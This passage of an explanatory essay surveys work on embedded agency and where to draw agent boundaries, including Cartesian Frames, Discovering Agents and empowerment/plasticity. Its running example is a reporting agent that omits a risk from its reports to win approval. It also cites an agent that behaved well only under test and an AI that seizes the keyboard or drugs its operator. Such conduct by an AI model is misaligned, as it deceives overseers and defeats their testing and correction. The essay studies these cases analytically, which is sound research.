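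Self-prediction therefore lets an agent represent the operator, but doesn't make her willing to use the agent. She would use it only if it followed a policy that was best before the test, even when a different action looks better afterwards. Updateless decision theory recommends following such a policy, but Wyeth and Hutter leave that theory outside the scope of their paper.

### What counts as an option

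Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant see such difficulties as part of a more general problem in *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is an embedded agent, meaning that it is itself part of the world it models and acts on. Flint summarizes four consequences:

- Nothing in the world marks out in advance which events are the agent's observations and actions.
- The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't contain a complete model of it.
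- Its actions may change the agent itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as everything else.

The operator's test is possible because the agent is an ordinary computer file that she can copy, read and run.

Garrabrant later developed a way to use the division between agent and environment without assuming that the world is already divided that way. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) describes a frame as a set A of things the agent could do, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a rule that assigns a possible world a · e to each pair. A frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state of the environment. Swapping the rows and columns makes the operator the agent and the machine her environment. The theory also defines maps from one frame to another, which take the first agent's options to the second agent's, and the second environment's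 states back to the first's.

The operator's test breaks the requirement that every pair gives a possible world. Suppose the rows are the two kinds of report an agent could file, and one column is "a perfect test has shown that this agent will report plainly". No possible world belongs in the cell where that column meets the row for omitting the risk. If the rows are whole policies instead, every cell has an entry:

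| | Operator tests agents | Operator uses any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | Gets the job and earns 0.5 | Gets the job and earns 0.5 |
| Omitting policy | Doesn't get the job and earns 0 | Gets the job and earns 0.8 |

In this frame, a plain policy is best if the probability that the operator tests agents is above 3/8. A workable boundary still exists, but the agent now chooses only a policy, and each report follows from that choice. For a trained agent, the training process makes the choice.

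### Finding the agents in a system

If the training process chooses the policy, it is no longer obvious which part of the system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying the agent by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This is also one of the tests for intent that Carroll and colleagues reviewed.

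In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left, which shows that its direction is a decision. They can also make the mouse's chance of getting the cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

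By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the process that trained it is.

People normally pass the test, since someone can tell them what has changed. Kenton and colleagues say that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. An operator modeled with fixed approval rates of 50% and 80% is closer to a tool, because those rates stay the same whatever her approvals lead to. The operator who tests agents changes her decision when the agent's policy changes.

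This matters for the test for control incentives that follows paths in a causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues add a node for each variable's mechanism, the rule for how that variable depends on others. They apply this to the recommender that maximizes predicted clicks. If the prediction model learned from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The original diagram has no path that shows this.

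Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables that aren't decisions. If a diagram represents the operator's approval as a chance event, her response to the agent's policy adds an arrow into that event's mechanism, so the diagram needs to represent her approval as a decision node instead.

The number of agents in the diagram can also change the path test's result. In one common design, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the diagram shows only the critic as an agent, the test finds no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's objective is to predict accurately. Yet the system as a whole is trying to influence the world. A simpler diagram that merges the actor and critic into one agent gives the right result.

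### Agency from both sides of the boundary

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only find agents relative to a choice of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on similar choices. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Deciding whether a system has any of these properties requires a prior choice. For example, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of her surroundings, and someone could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of keeping it there. The choice of boundary can even affect which policy is optimal.

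Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames predict behaviour better than others. They suggest predictive power themselves as a possible way to choose. By that standard, an operator who tests agents belongs in the model as a decision-maker, since a fixed transition function would predict that omitting the risk earns 0.8.

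*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes influence without specifying which side is the agent. An agent turns a history into an action and an environment turns a history into an observation, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. An agent's empowerment is how much information its actions carry into later observations. Its plasticity is how much information its observations carry into later actions.

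"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's empowerment always equals its environment's plasticity, and that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, how much Alice can influence Bob's play equals how much his play responds to hers.

Suppose the reporting agent files plain reports and reports that omit a risk equally often, and the operator approves 50% of the plain reports and 80% of the others. Each report then carries about 0.07 bits of information into her answer. This amount is both the agent's empowerment and the operator's plasticity. If she approved only 20% of the plain reports, the amount would be about 0.28 bits. Like the transition function, this measure doesn't show whether the reports informed or misled her.

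Empowerment also measures variation rather than effect. If only the agent's actual policy counts, an agent that omits the risk every week has zero empowerment because its reports never vary, even though omitting the risk gets 80% of them approved instead of 50%. The paper's general definition avoids this problem by taking the maximum over all the policies an agent could follow.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize both empowerment and plasticity over the same period, because the two share a limit. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from watching it. If the operator can only approve or reject, her answers carry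 at most one bit a week, and an agent that fully controlled them would learn nothing from her.

### Where the person ends

The models still treat the person's side of the boundary as clear, since each has a variable for what she does. John Wentworth's forum post *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* argues that real people have no such output channel. He imagines an AI that infers what its operator wants from what she types. The AI might take control of the keyboard, or it might treat the text produced by a cat walking across the keys as an instruction. A filter for cat typing might also remove something confusing but important that the operator typed.

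A microphone or a camera would be better in some ways but eventually run into similar problems. Uncertainty about which channel is right doesn't help either, because no channel carries everything the person expresses and nothing else.

The inside of a person is no easier to define. An AI that identifies people by their appearance could alter them with drugs and still recognize them. People also change themselves deliberately, such as by drinking to lower their inhibitions, so ignoring what they want while drunk may go against what they wanted while sober. Their values can also depend on things that never happen. Someone may enjoy a meal less because she gave up one that was nearly as good, and may resent being forced into a choice she would have made anyway. A model that records only which option she ends up with omits these effects.

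### When a rough boundary is good enough

An engineer might reply that every model leaves something out. Flint, who criticizes the agent model, agrees it works well for a program that plays Atari games. He also considers it useful for designing a robot vacuum cleaner, even though the robot is part of the room it cleans.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the boundary is exact. The paper represents an agent as a region inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a region one step ahead requires knowing the region and the cells around it, and each further step requires a wider ring of cells.

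If the only outside cells that can affect an agent's interior over a given number of steps are its inputs, the agent is provably equivalent to an ordinary policy in a partially observable MDP. An embedded agent can therefore have a sharp boundary. A robot vacuum cleaner nearly meets this condition as long as nobody opens it. Developers who edit a model's parameters violate it, because they change the model's interior without going through its inputs.

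A commenter on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* made the corresponding reply about people, arguing that AI systems will need common sense to be useful, and that we already use common sense to ignore the cat. Wentworth answered that a system trained to predict what someone types will, if it predicts well enough, predict the typing and not what she wants. The commenter expected training to produce a system that predicts what she wants, because that is simpler, but called this an empirical bet and accepted that it might fail for arbitrarily powerful systems.

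Today's chatbots usually understand what people mean by an instruction, which supports the commenter's view. The GPT-4o update, which rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks, is closer to Wentworth's worry.

The operator's test is harder to dismiss as a detail, because companies routinely test AI models and use the results to decide whether to release, change or withdraw them. Whether a model of the agent can safely omit the test depends on how the agent learns. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, a model without the supervisor's test would have predicted Q-learning's policy correctly, because the test had no effect on what Q-learning learned. The same model would not have predicted that evolution strategies would produce an agent that behaved well only in the simulation.
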